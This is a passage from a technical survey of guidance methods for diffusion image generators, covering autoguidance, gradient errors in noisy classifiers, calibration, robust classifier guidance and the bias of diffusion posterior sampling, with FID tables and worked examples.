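A stronger pull towards a class explains why guided images match the class better, but not why they are sharper. Karras and colleagues trace the sharpness to training, which penalises a generator heavily for missing any training image. A network of limited size therefore spreads some probability into the gaps around the data, and samples from those gaps look broken. The unconditional network has a harder task and spreads its probability even more widely. For the small EDM2 model, its FID is 11.67, compared with 2.56 for the conditional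 network. The difference between the two networks' score estimates therefore points back towards the data as well as towards the class.

If this is right, the second effect should be available without the first. Karras and colleagues replaced the unconditional network with a smaller, less trained version of the conditional one and gave both the same label:

guided prediction = weak prediction + s × (strong prediction - weak prediction)

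This method is called autoguidance. It moves the sample further in the direction in which the better network's prediction differs from the worse one's, so it changes almost nothing where the two predictions match. The table compares the best FID for each method.

| Generator | No guidance | Classifier-free | Limited interval | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2 small, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
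| EDM2 largest, 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2 small, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | not given | 1.01 |
| EDM2 small without labels, 512 pixels | 11.67 | not applicable | not applicable | 3.86 |

The last row shows that autoguidance also works when there is no class to aim for. Limiting it to an interval of noise levels made the results slightly worse, which fits the idea that guidance avoids the harm at high noise when both networks have the same target.

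Karras and colleagues tested this explanation in a controlled experiment. They damaged a good model by switching off 5 per cent of its internal units at random, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had lost 10 per cent of its units, and had an FID of 15.00, brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance also undid the damage when both models were instead degraded by adding noise to their inputs. But it did not help at all when one model had lost units and the other had noisy inputs. The weak model's errors must therefore be of the same kind as the strong model's, only larger.

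This condition limits the method because artificially damaging a finished model did not produce a useful guide, so someone has to train a weak model or keep an early snapshot. The extra training was only 3.6 per cent for the small model and about 11 per cent for the largest, but developers of large image generators rarely release such snapshots.

### What newer work has achieved

Several later systems use autoguidance or a variant of it. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reached an FID of 1.13 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels with autoguidance at a scale of 1.42, using a weak model that took about 0.05 per cent of the main model's training compute. With the same kind of generator, classifier-free guidance made the FID worse when applied from the first step, and was competitive only with a carefully tuned guidance interval. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with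 the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) takes the weak prediction from an intermediate layer of the main network, so it needs no separate weak model. It reached an FID of 0.99 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 1.01 for autoguidance.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, move the correction into training. Instead of the clean image x_0, the network learns to predict

x_0 + α × (x_0 - weak prediction)

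where α is usually 0.4. The weak model is then no longer needed. At 256 by 256 pixels, this improved the unguided FID of one generator from 1.56 to 1.15. Guidance at sampling time still helped, with the best guided FID falling from 1.04 to 0.99, but the best scale dropped from 1.78 to 1.20, as it would if the network had already learned part of the correction. Compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's figures at the same resolution, 10.94 without guidance and 4.59 with it, better generators now account for most of the progress. At this level, small differences in FID may also mean little to a viewer. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues already considered ImageNet a poor test of how good images look.

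Autoguidance has not replaced classifier-free guidance everywhere. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) examines when each works. In a two-dimensional example with 4 intricate classes and a well-trained network, classifier-free guidance left parts of each class without samples, while autoguidance still covered them. With 24 simple classes and a poorly trained network, autoguidance left samples outside their classes, and classifier-free guidance moved them back inside. Text-to-image models resemble the second case in that they have a very large number of possible conditions.

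The same work measured how much closer each method brought an ImageNet model's predictions to the best possible predictions for its training set. Classifier-free guidance helped most at high noise and autoguidance at low noise, so the proposed sampler switches from one to the other. The study that advised against classifier-free guidance at high noise measured something different, so the two findings need not conflict. At high noise, classifier-free guidance can reduce variety even while it corrects a weak model's errors in the subject of an image, and a model that already gets the subject right loses variety without that benefit.

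Other methods adjust the scale during sampling. Jiang and Ma derived a schedule from their formula for the guided distribution and tested it on three versions of Stable Diffusion. It generally kept more diversity than a constant scale at low and moderate strengths, and deteriorated less at high ones. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small policy to choose the scale from the current sample and noise level. Training it with the KL divergence gave better recall, while using the reverse KL divergence gave better precision.

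### Choosing the scale

The best value of s varies with the model and the sampling setup, so each combination needs its own search. With 250 steps, Dhariwal and Nichol's best classifier scales for labelled generators were 0.5 at 128 pixels, 1 at 256 pixels and 4 at 512 pixels. With 25 steps of the deterministic sampler, they were 1.25, 2.5 and 9. In the previous section's exact examples, the deterministic sampler concentrates samples more at the same s, which would suggest a lower scale. The best scales here were higher, but the number of steps also changed, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

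The best scale also depends on the measure. For ordinary classifier-free guidance of the small EDM2 model, it was 1.4 by FID and 1.9 by FD-DINOv2. People use even higher scales for text prompts because they care more about each picture matching the prompt than about variety across pictures. *Guidance Matters*, for example, uses 5.5 as its standard setting for Stable Diffusion XL.

The right guidance strength depends on how much diversity the application needs. A model that generates training data for another system needs high recall, while an illustrator who keeps one picture out of ten can accept much lower recall. Ho and Salimans warn that losing diversity can do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

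To reduce the compute needed for the search, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest starting with 5,000 samples per setting instead of 50,000, which makes evaluation ten times faster. To find an interval, they first search for the upper noise limit with the lower limit at zero, then raise the lower limit, which has little effect on quality and mainly saves compute. For each scale, it helps to record precision and recall as well as FID, and to plot FID against the share of samples that have the desired property. *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares methods with such a plot, and a trained noisy classifier still gives the highest accuracy at a given FID. A separate classifier should judge whether the samples have the property, because the guiding classifier's confidence was misleading at scale 1. Someone should also look at the images, since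 oversaturated colours can raise a preference score.

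## When does an accurate classifier steer badly?

A noisy classifier's training loss depends only on the probabilities it outputs, but guidance uses the gradient of their logarithm. A function can have nearly correct values and a very wrong gradient, so a classifier can predict labels well and still push samples in the wrong direction.

### Right in value, wrong in slope

Adding a small, fast ripple, δ sin(nx), to any function changes its values by at most δ, but it changes the slope by δn cos(nx), which can be as large as δn. With δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the values are off by at most 0.01 and the slope by up to 10.

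The same can happen to a classifier. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the data, so the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere and the correct guidance gradient is zero. A classifier that outputs 0.5 × (1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)) stays between 0.495 and 0.505. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.69317, against a minimum of 0.69315, but its guidance gradient swings between about -10 and 10. In the earlier example with classes centred on -2 and +2, the correct gradient never exceeded 4.

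*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, by Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, turns this observation into a theorem. It uses two measures of error:

- The KL error is the KL divergence from the true label probabilities at a noised sample to the classifier's, averaged over noised samples. It equals the classifier's cross-entropy loss minus the lowest loss any classifier could reach.
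- The gradient error is the average squared distance between the true guidance gradient and the learned one, over noised samples of the target class.

The theorem needs only a differentiable true probability and some target-class samples whose label is uncertain. There is then always a sequence of classifiers whose KL error shrinks to zero while the gradient error does not. To build one, Sahu and colleagues take the region where p(y | x) stays below some ceiling under 1, and multiply p(y | x) there by 1 + δ sin(n x_1), where x_1 is the first coordinate. They rescale the other classes so that the probabilities still add up to one. The ceiling leaves room for the ripple to raise the probability without passing 1. The guidance gradient gains the term

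δ n cos(n x_1) / (1 + δ sin(n x_1))

When n is large, the squared cosine averages one half whatever the density of the data, so the gradient error grows in proportion to δ²n². The KL error is at most a constant multiple of δ. If δ = 1/n, the KL error goes to zero as n grows, but the gradient error stays constant. If δ = 1/sqrt(n), the KL error still goes to zero, but the gradient error grows without limit.

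A simulation in 50 dimensions confirmed both cases. The data were standard normal, and the probability of the target label was 0.5 + 0.3 tanh(x_1), with the ripple added wherever that probability was below 0.7. As n rose from 10 to 1,000 with δ = 1/n, the KL error fell from about 2 × 10^-3 to 2 × 10^-7, while the gradient error stayed near 0.343. That is nearly twice the average squared length of the true gradient, which is about 0.18.

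With δ = 1/sqrt(n), the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300 over the same range, while the reported KL error fell from about 2 × 10^-2 to 2 × 10^-3. The final KL value should probably be 2 × 10^-4, because for small ripples the KL error is proportional to δ², which falls a hundredfold here.

These classifiers are artificial, and ordinary training is not designed to produce a ripple. The theorem proves only that a classifier with a low loss can still have one.

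### When a low loss does guarantee a good gradient

The true probabilities can't ripple arbitrarily fast, because adding noise to the data blurs them. The true guidance gradient at signal share a is

sqrt(a)/(1 - a) × (denoised average within the class - overall denoised average)

If every clean sample lies within a distance R of the origin, both averages do too, so the gradient's length is at most 2 sqrt(a) R/(1 - a).

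The positive theorem of Sahu and colleagues asks the classifier to obey the same limit, a similar limit on curvature, and tighter limits that may fail only with small probability. Write ε² for the KL error, d for the number of dimensions and p(y) for the share of the target class. If the classifier meets the conditions, the gradient error is at most about

ε d / ((1 - a) p(y))

up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

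Smoothness helps because limited curvature restricts how steep a bounded function can be. In one dimension, if a function on the whole line never exceeds v in size and its second derivative never exceeds c, its squared slope is at most 2vc. With a steeper slope, the function would exceed v in size before it could level off. A KL error of ε² allows typical errors of order ε in the log-probability, so with limited curvature the squared slope of those errors is also of order ε. The full proof uses integration by parts to reach a similar result for averages. A hundredfold cut in the KL error therefore guarantees only a tenfold cut in the squared gradient error, or about a threefold cut in the error's typical length.

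This rate can't be improved. In the coin-flip example, suppose the classifier's log-odds are 2ε sin(x/sqrt(ε)). Their second derivative stays bounded as ε shrinks, so the classifier counts as smooth. Its KL error is about ε²/4, and its gradient error is about ε/2. The example varies along only one coordinate, so it shows that the power of ε can't be improved, but not that the factor d is necessary. For the factor d, Sahu and colleagues point to distributions with independent coordinates, where the errors of separate coordinates add up.

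In the earlier paper *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that when a sufficiently smooth estimate converges to the true density, its log-gradient converges too. They gave no rate of convergence, and they assumed a density bounded away from zero. Sahu and colleagues object that this assumption excludes regions where data are very rare.

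The newer theorem also requires ε to be no more than p(y)/sqrt(2). For one of a thousand equally common classes, as in ImageNet, this means the KL error must be below 5 × 10^-7. Even the one per cent ripple in the coin-flip example has a KL error 50 times as large. Sahu and colleagues also warn that typical deep networks may not satisfy the probabilistic smoothness conditions. So the theorem is a reason to prefer smooth classifiers, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifiers people use will steer well.

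Two experiments tested the role of smoothness in trained classifiers. The first fitted a Gaussian mixture classifier to between 200 and 5,000 samples from two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions. More training data reduced both the KL error and the gradient error. This classifier had the same mathematical form as the true distribution, which made smoothness easy to achieve.

The second experiment compared two neural networks trained on noised pictures of handwritten digits. They had the same layers, but one used smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied between layers) and the other used activation functions with sharp corners, where the slope jumps. Their accuracies were similar, at 86.7 and 86.1 per cent, as were their losses, at 0.4013 and 0.4018, but guidance with the smooth network more often produced digits that a separate classifier recognised as the intended ones.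 The true gradient for digits is unknown, so the test could compare only the resulting samples. The result supports the theory, but it comes from only one pair of networks.

### From gradient error to finished samples

Sahu and colleagues also bound the effect of a bad gradient on the finished samples. They compare a real guided sampler with an ideal one that has exact scores, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The KL divergence from the ideal output to the real output is at most a constant times

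(score error + s² × gradient error + step error) / p(y)^s

plus a small term for the starting noise. The score and gradient errors are totals over the whole run, weighted by the length of each step, and the step error also grows with s.

Because of the factor s², doubling the guidance scale quadruples the weight of the same gradient error. The divisor makes the bound very loose for rare classes. If p(y) is 0.001, dividing by it multiplies the errors by a thousand at s = 1 and by a million at s = 2. The bound also doesn't limit the distance to the tilted distribution, which even the ideal sampler generally fails to match at scales above 1.

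### Classifiers that are sure too soon

A ripple makes the gradient too large. Overconfidence can make it too small.

A neural classifier computes one raw output, called a logit, for each class. It turns the logits f_i into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The guidance gradient is then

(1 - p(y | x)) × (gradient of f_y - average gradient of the other logits)

where the average weights each class by its probability. Once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.999, the first factor is 0.001 and steering almost stops. For an exact classifier this is correct, since the sample is already where it should be. An overconfident classifier stops steering while the sample could still belong to another class.

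Suppose a classifier for the classes centred on -2 and +2 doubles the correct log-odds. Its accuracy is unchanged because it still favours the right class, but it is overconfident. At x = 0.5 it outputs 0.98 instead of 0.88, and its gradient is 0.14 instead of 0.48. At x = -0.5 its gradient is 7.9 instead of 3.5. The classifier therefore pushes too hard on the wrong side and too weakly on the correct side.

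Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that for the most confident quarter of samples, a classifier was almost certain through most of the sampling run. They treat this as overconfidence, but high confidence early in a run may be justified. In the high-dimensional mixtures discussed earlier, the classes barely overlap even when a sample is still almost all noise, so an exact classifier would be nearly certain even then. Detecting overconfidence requires comparing confidence with accuracy.

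### Does better calibration help?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Ma and colleagues measured ECE along the sampling path for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. They compared Dhariwal and Nichol's noisy classifier with ResNet, a standard classifier of clean photographs, which received the denoised average as its input.

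| Classifier | Average ECE | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy classifier | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| ResNet | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| ResNet, then the noisy classifier for the last 50 of 250 steps | 0.28 | 6.94 |

The noisy classifier was better calibrated only in the last 50 steps, although it was trained on every noise level. FID improved with calibration, but this comparison includes only three classifiers, and they differ in more than calibration.

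Ma and colleagues also replaced ResNet's sharp-cornered activations with smooth ones. As they made the activations smoother, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.07 and FID from 7.17 to 6.61. Because smoothness and calibration improved together, the experiment can't separate their effects on FID.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a classifier steer well. A classifier that gives every image the same probabilities, equal to the overall shares of the classes, is perfectly calibrated, but its gradient is zero, so it provides no steering. Adding a fast ripple of tiny amplitude to a classifier's probabilities would also hardly change its expected calibration error (ECE), but could change its gradient a lot.

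Ma and colleagues addressed fading guidance more directly by giving the two parts of the log-probability separate multipliers, called temperatures:

τ1 f_y - log(sum of exp(τ2 f_i) over all classes)

When the classifier becomes certain of class y, the gradient of this expression tends to (τ1 - τ2) times the gradient of f_y, which is zero if the temperatures are equal. If τ1 is larger than τ2, the gradient keeps pushing samples towards the class. The expression is then no longer the log of a probability, so this steering is a deliberate departure from Bayes' rule. Together, all the changes lowered the FID of ResNet guidance from 7.17 to 5.19 without adding sampling time.

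Javid and colleagues tried to build calibration into training. They took the noisy classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol and trained it for another 12,000 iterations, adding this penalty for each sample to the cross-entropy loss:

sqrt((confidence - correct)² + 0.0001)

Here "correct" is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. FID fell from 6.15 to 5.94, averaged over three runs with 10,000 images each. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66.

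Calibration probably does not explain this gain. ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within each group, whereas the penalty compares confidence on each sample with whether that prediction was right. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 similar images. With the calibrated confidence of 0.8, the average penalty is about 0.32, but with a confidence of 1 it is only about 0.20. The penalty therefore favors overconfidence whenever the classifier is right more than half the time, although the cross-entropy loss discourages it. Slightly stronger guidance would also produce this higher precision and lower recall.

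These FIDs come from 10,000 images, which give higher values than the usual 50,000. Figures from different papers are hard to compare even at the same sample size. Using the original noisy classifier with 10,000 images and 250 steps, Ma and colleagues measured an FID of 8.27, while Javid and colleagues measured 6.15. This difference is larger than most of the improvements either paper reports.

### Steering towards a less certain answer

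The other proposal of Javid and colleagues changes the sampler and leaves the classifier alone. It subtracts a penalty from the log-probability that guidance climbs:

log p(y | x) - α × (divergence between q and the classifier's output)

Here q is a fixed set of class probabilities, with 90 per cent spread evenly over all thousand classes and the remaining 10 per cent added to the target. The weight α is about 0.1.

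For the KL divergence from q to the classifier's output, the penalty contributes

α × (average logit gradient under q - average logit gradient under the classifier's output)

This term does not vanish when the classifier becomes certain. Javid and colleagues describe it as strengthening the pull towards the target while preserving variety. By their formula, it strengthens that pull only while the classifier gives the target a probability below about 10 per cent. Above that, it pulls towards lower confidence. With equal temperatures and α = 0.1, the whole expression is highest when the classifier gives the target about 92 per cent. So the method mainly keeps the sampler from pushing the classifier's confidence up the last few per cent.

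The baseline was Ma and colleagues' full method, with the same generator, 250 steps and 50,000 images. The table includes two other divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and compares both sets of probabilities with their average.

| Penalty | FID, ResNet-50 | Recall | FID, ResNet-101 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.37 | 0.60 | 2.19 | 0.58 |
| KL from classifier's output to q | 2.33 | 0.61 | 2.17 | 0.59 |
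| KL from q to classifier's output | 2.29 | 0.61 | 2.14 | 0.59 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.27 | 0.62 | 2.13 | 0.60 |

All three penalties improved FID and recall with both classifiers, and they ranked in the same order each time. Precision hardly changed. The gains were small. Replacing ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-101 improved the baseline's FID by 0.18, three times as much as adding the best penalty to ResNet-101. The results also depend on tuning, since moving α from 0.09 to 0.08 raised the FID with the Jensen–Shannon penalty from 2.13 to 2.17, which removes most of the gain.

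With 10,000 images, the KL penalty from q to the classifier's output lowered the FID from 5.34 to 5.12. Two simpler remedies lowered it less. Rewarding uncertainty of any kind brought the FID to 5.30 and raised recall from 0.67 to 0.69, but Javid and colleagues point out that such a reward doesn't depend on the target class and can pull a sample away from it. Giving more weight to the less confident samples in each batch brought the FID to 5.28.

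### Gradients that fool the classifier

A gradient can also point towards the kind of change that an adversarial attack makes. Tiny changes add up because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 of them. Suppose the slope of the log-odds of "corgi" with respect to each number has a magnitude of 0.05 and a sign that looks random. Changing every number by 0.004 in the right direction, about half a grey level on a scale from -1 to 1, raises the log-odds by 9.8. That is enough to raise the classifier's probability of "corgi" from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent, while the picture looks the same.

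Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, argued that such gradients were limiting classifier guidance. They cited a 2020 proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and extended it to noisy classifiers. That result needs care when applied to guidance, because adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the logits' gradients but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss and the guidance gradient, unchanged. The rippled classifiers are stronger evidence, because their guidance gradient does change, with a small increase in loss.

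Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". Their images at scale 10 support this, but at scale 1 the classifier's confidence didn't match the pictures, which is closer to what adversarial gradients would produce.

The two papers are compatible because they tested different things. Kawar and colleagues tested the gradient without a generator. They started from a picture and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the probability of another class, and the ordinary noisy classifier added more meaningless noise than their own classifier did. In guided sampling, the generator's score also pulls the sample back towards realistic images at every step, so it can remove much of a noise-like pattern before the next one. Good final images therefore don't prove that the gradient was accurate, because the generator may have removed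 the useless part of it.

### Training a classifier against attacks

Kawar and colleagues addressed this problem with adversarial training. They added noise to each training image, then altered it in up to seven small steps, following the gradient that most increased the classifier's loss. The total change had a length of at most 0.5, or about 0.002 per number if spread evenly. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier mislabeled the image, because full attacks on very noisy images would have overwhelmed the network early in training. They then trained the classifier to give the altered image its original label.

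This makes the loss depend on the gradient. For a small attack of length r, the worst-case loss is approximately

-log p(y | x) + r × (length of the gradient of log p(y | x))

The second term is r times the length of the guidance gradient for the correct label. Adversarial training therefore penalises long guidance gradients, including those caused by ripples. The penalty also shortens gradients that should be long, so a robust classifier gives a biased estimate of the true gradient. This may be why it worked best at a classifier scale of 1, while the ordinary classifier worked best at 0.5.

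Kawar and colleagues used the architecture, labelled generator and 250 sampling steps of Dhariwal and Nichol at 128 by 128 pixels.

| Guidance | Classifier scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary classifier | 1 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The third row, from Dhariwal and Nichol, allows a fairer comparison because its precision equals that of the robust classifier. At that precision, the robust classifier has slightly better FID and recall, so it offers a modest gain beyond the usual trade of variety for quality. The later ResNet methods reached much lower FIDs on the same benchmark without adversarial training.

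People also preferred the robust classifier's images by a modest margin. Kawar and colleagues showed raters 200 pairs of images, each from the same class and random seed, and asked which was more realistic and closer to the description. Raters chose the robust classifier's image in 40.4 per cent of 5,018 answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4 per cent, and expressed no preference in the rest. The ordinary classifier ran at scale 0.5, where its precision is lower, so the choice of scale may explain part of the preference.

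## Can a classifier or reward built for finished samples do the steering?

Most downloadable classifiers were trained only on clean photographs. Reward models, which are networks or formulas that score a sample, for example by how much viewers would like it, are also built for finished samples. If they could guide a half-finished sample, nobody would have to train a new classifier on noisy samples for each property.

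*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two ways to use a reward during sampling. You can train a new version of the reward on noised images, or estimate the clean image from the noised one and score that estimate. Estimating needs no training because the generator's noise prediction already gives the average clean image for a given noised one.

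### Scoring the denoised average

The shortcut replaces the noisy classifier's output with p(y | m(x_t)), the ordinary classifier's output for the denoised average m(x_t). The guidance gradient is then the gradient of log p(y | m(x_t)) with respect to the noised sample x_t.

By the chain rule, this gradient combines the slope of the log-probability at m with the rate at which m changes as x_t changes. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, use a standard formula for that rate:

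rate of change of m = sqrt(a)/(1 - a) × covariance of the possible clean samples

The push is therefore strongest in directions where the clean sample is still uncertain. Computing it requires a backward pass through the generator as well as the classifier. In the ResNet experiments of the previous section, Javid and colleagues avoided the pass through the generator by taking the gradient with respect to m and adding it directly to the sampler's mean. This leaves out the covariance.

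The shortcut comes from research on inverse problems, where y is an indirect measurement of an image, such as a blurred photograph or a medical scan. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) explains that the formula for the measurement's probability applies to clean images, but that there is usually no explicit formula for noised ones. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first diffusion methods handled only linear measurements. In 2023, Hyungjin Chung and colleagues extended them to nonlinear measurements by scoring the denoised average, a method they called diffusion posterior sampling (DPS). Universal Guidance and FreeDoM applied the same idea to more tasks, and Training-Free Guidance later combined the variants in one framework.

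In *GUIDE*, Cywiński, Deja and colleagues (2024) used Universal Guidance with a classifier trained only on clean images. In one demonstration, they took a generator trained only on goldfish and tiger sharks and steered it simultaneously towards one of the two fish and a class it had never seen. The samples were still fish, but they had features of the unseen class, such as the oblong shape of a baguette or a snowy background. This is expected from Bayes' rule, because multiplying by p(y | x) cannot make a picture likely if the generator gives it almost no probability.

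Cywiński and colleagues found the borrowed features useful when training a classifier on one group of classes after another. They used generated pictures of earlier classes to keep the classifier from forgetting those classes. Steering the pictures towards the newest classes raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into five groups of classes, from 28.3 to 41.7 per cent.

### The probability of an average is not the average probability

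An exact noisy classifier averages p(y | x_0) over the possible clean samples. The shortcut averages the samples first, then evaluates the probability at that average. The difference between the two is called the Jensen gap.

Suppose the clean value is -2 or +2 with equal chance, and the property is "far from zero", with

p(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(10 - 5x²))

Both clean values have the property with probability 0.99995, so the exact probability is 0.99995 for every noised value and the exact guidance gradient is zero. But at x = 0, halfway between the clean values, the formula gives 0.00005. The table shows the shortcut's effect at the centre of the noised +2 group.

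| Signal share a | Denoised average | Variance of the possible clean values | Shortcut's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 3.99 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 3.30 | 0.0015 |
| 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 1.87 | 0.49 | 0.9995 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 0.99995 |

At a = 0.1 and a noised value of 0.2, the shortcut's gradient is 3.8, while the correct gradient is zero and the unconditional score is only -0.12. The damage is limited in this example because the incorrect gradient is equally strong on both sides and half the samples still end at each clean value.

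The shortcut does worse with the opposite property, "close to zero". Neither clean value has this property, so the exact gradient is again zero. But the classifier gives the midpoint a probability of almost 1, so the shortcut pulls noised samples towards a value that never occurs in the data. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found this kind of failure in their experiments, where some samples matched the measurement but had no support in the data.

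The table also shows when the shortcut is safe. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) proves that if a function's slope changes at a rate of at most L, the function's average exceeds its value at the average by at most L/2 times the total variance of the possible clean samples. That variance is large at high noise and shrinks as sampling proceeds. At low noise, it stays large only for samples that could still lead to very different clean samples.

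If the possible clean samples are spread out, the shortcut is exact only when the likelihood is linear in the clean sample, as *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so it can't be linear over the whole space unless it is constant. Geyfman and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that if p(y | x) is not constant and has a maximum among the possible clean samples, the shortcut gives the wrong probability for some x_t at every intermediate noise level. The denoised average can lie at the maximum, but the correct probability is an average over the possible clean samples, so it reaches the maximum only if all of them do.

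These results concern the probability itself, whereas guidance uses the gradient of its logarithm. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) describes a separate weakness: even a good approximation of the probability may have an unreliable gradient.

### What the error does to finished samples

The effect on finished samples has an exact formula in one simple case. Let the clean values be standard normal, and suppose an instrument whose noise has variance v has measured the value as 1. Given x_t, the clean value is Gaussian with mean sqrt(a) x_t and variance 1 - a, so

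exact gradient = sqrt(a) (1 - sqrt(a) x_t) / (v + 1 - a)

shortcut gradient = sqrt(a) (1 - sqrt(a) x_t) / v

The shortcut leaves out 1 - a, the remaining uncertainty about the clean value. For v = 0.1, this makes its gradient 10.9 times too large at a = 0.01, 6 times at a = 0.5, and 1.1 times at a = 0.99. Solving the reverse equations gives the finished distributions.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
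|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution given the measurement | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| Shortcut, stochastic sampler | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Shortcut, deterministic sampler | 1.16 | 0.00005 |

Both samplers fit the measurement too closely and produce too little variety, much as they would with a higher guidance scale. The deterministic sampler even overshoots the measured value.

Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for more general data in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*. They derive an exact formula for the ratio between the correct density and the density that DPS produces, assuming perfect scores and infinitely small steps. For linear measurements with Gaussian noise, the formula implies that DPS behaves approximately as if the measurement were less noisy than it is.

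In a two-dimensional example, the data form two humps and the measurement gives the second coordinate as 0. Half the samples should fall in each hump. DPS put about 99 per cent in the hump nearer the measured value and also shifted the samples within each hump towards that value.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil studied sampling at intermediate noise levels, using a finite set of examples as the data distribution so that they could compute the correct answer. They found that the relative weights of the humps can be wrong even with a linear measurement and Gaussian noise. Errors also occur when the correct distribution has only one hump but the original data have several. In medicine, a rare possibility such as a tumour may matter most, so wrong proportions can be serious even if every image looks realistic.

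Some methods approximate the distribution of possible clean samples with a Gaussian around the denoised average, instead of a single point. With the right variance, this approximation is exact in the standard normal example above. But Geyfman and colleagues prove that the usual version fails for data with two humps, and Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that Gaussian versions tend to settle on one hump too early.

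DPS can also be unstable. The original algorithm divides the gradient by the current mismatch with the measurement and does not reduce the push when steps get shorter. Near a perfect match, each step still moves the sample by a roughly fixed distance, so it jumps past the target and back. When Porteous and colleagues steered a digit generator towards the digit 3, this made the last few images alternate between two patterns. They show that shorter steps can't fix the problem. Practitioners often avoid it by switching guidance off before the end, which changes the finished distribution again.

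### How well does the shortcut work in practice?

Geyfman and colleagues tested DPS on five inference problems for which correct samples were available. They trained a classifier to distinguish each method's samples from the correct ones. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. Its accuracy on DPS samples averaged 0.80 over the five problems and reached 0.998 on one. Extra computing time generally did not help methods of this kind.

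The same paper shows why people still use the shortcut. When reconstructing images of black holes from radio-telescope data, DPS reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.86, compared with 22.67 and 24.28 for two traditional methods. Higher values mean a closer match to the true image. A method can therefore produce a good single reconstruction while misjudging how uncertain that reconstruction is. *DAISI* (2025), which presents a method for combining forecasts with observations, uses DPS as one option and notes that the approximation works well in many inverse problems despite its bias.

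Geyfman and colleagues' own method estimates the exact average. At each step it generates K possible clean samples from x_t, weights each by p(y | x), and steers towards their weighted mean. In the example with clean values of -2 and +2, the samples have equal weights, so on average the method adds no false push. It also doesn't need the classifier's gradient. On the five problems it averaged 0.527, close to the ideal 0.5.

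The disadvantage is how long it takes. Finishing 512 candidates at every step with the ordinary sampler took about 23 hours per black-hole image, compared with 24 seconds for DPS. A generator that finishes a sample in one pass cut the 23 hours to 2.9 minutes, with the same score of 26.10. Using 65,536 candidates raised the score to 27.08 but took about 6 hours. The method also fails if the property is so rare that none of the candidates has it.

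*REPA-G* instead applies its score to the generator's own internal features, computed from the noised sample. This requires a generator trained to align those features with those of a clean-image encoder. With an unaligned generator, steering towards a reference image's full set of features worsened the FID from 45 to 71.

### A reward can define a classifier

Classifiers output probabilities, but many goals come as scores. Suppose a reward r(x) is never above zero. Any reward with a known maximum can meet this condition by subtracting the maximum. Now imagine a label y that equals 1 with probability

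p(y = 1 | x) = exp(η r(x))

where η is a positive number. This is a valid probability because the exponent is never positive. By Bayes' rule, the samples with y = 1 have the density

p*(x) = p(x) exp(η r(x)) / Z

where Z makes the density integrate to one.

This density is also the best compromise between a high reward and staying close to the original generator. Among all densities q, it maximises

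average reward under q - (1/η) × KL divergence from q to p

To prove this, take the logarithm of p* and solve for the reward:

r(x) = (1/η) (log p*(x) - log p(x) + log Z)

Putting this formula into the objective cancels the log p(x) terms and leaves

(1/η) (log Z - KL divergence from q to p*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the remaining divergence is smallest, at zero, when q = p*.

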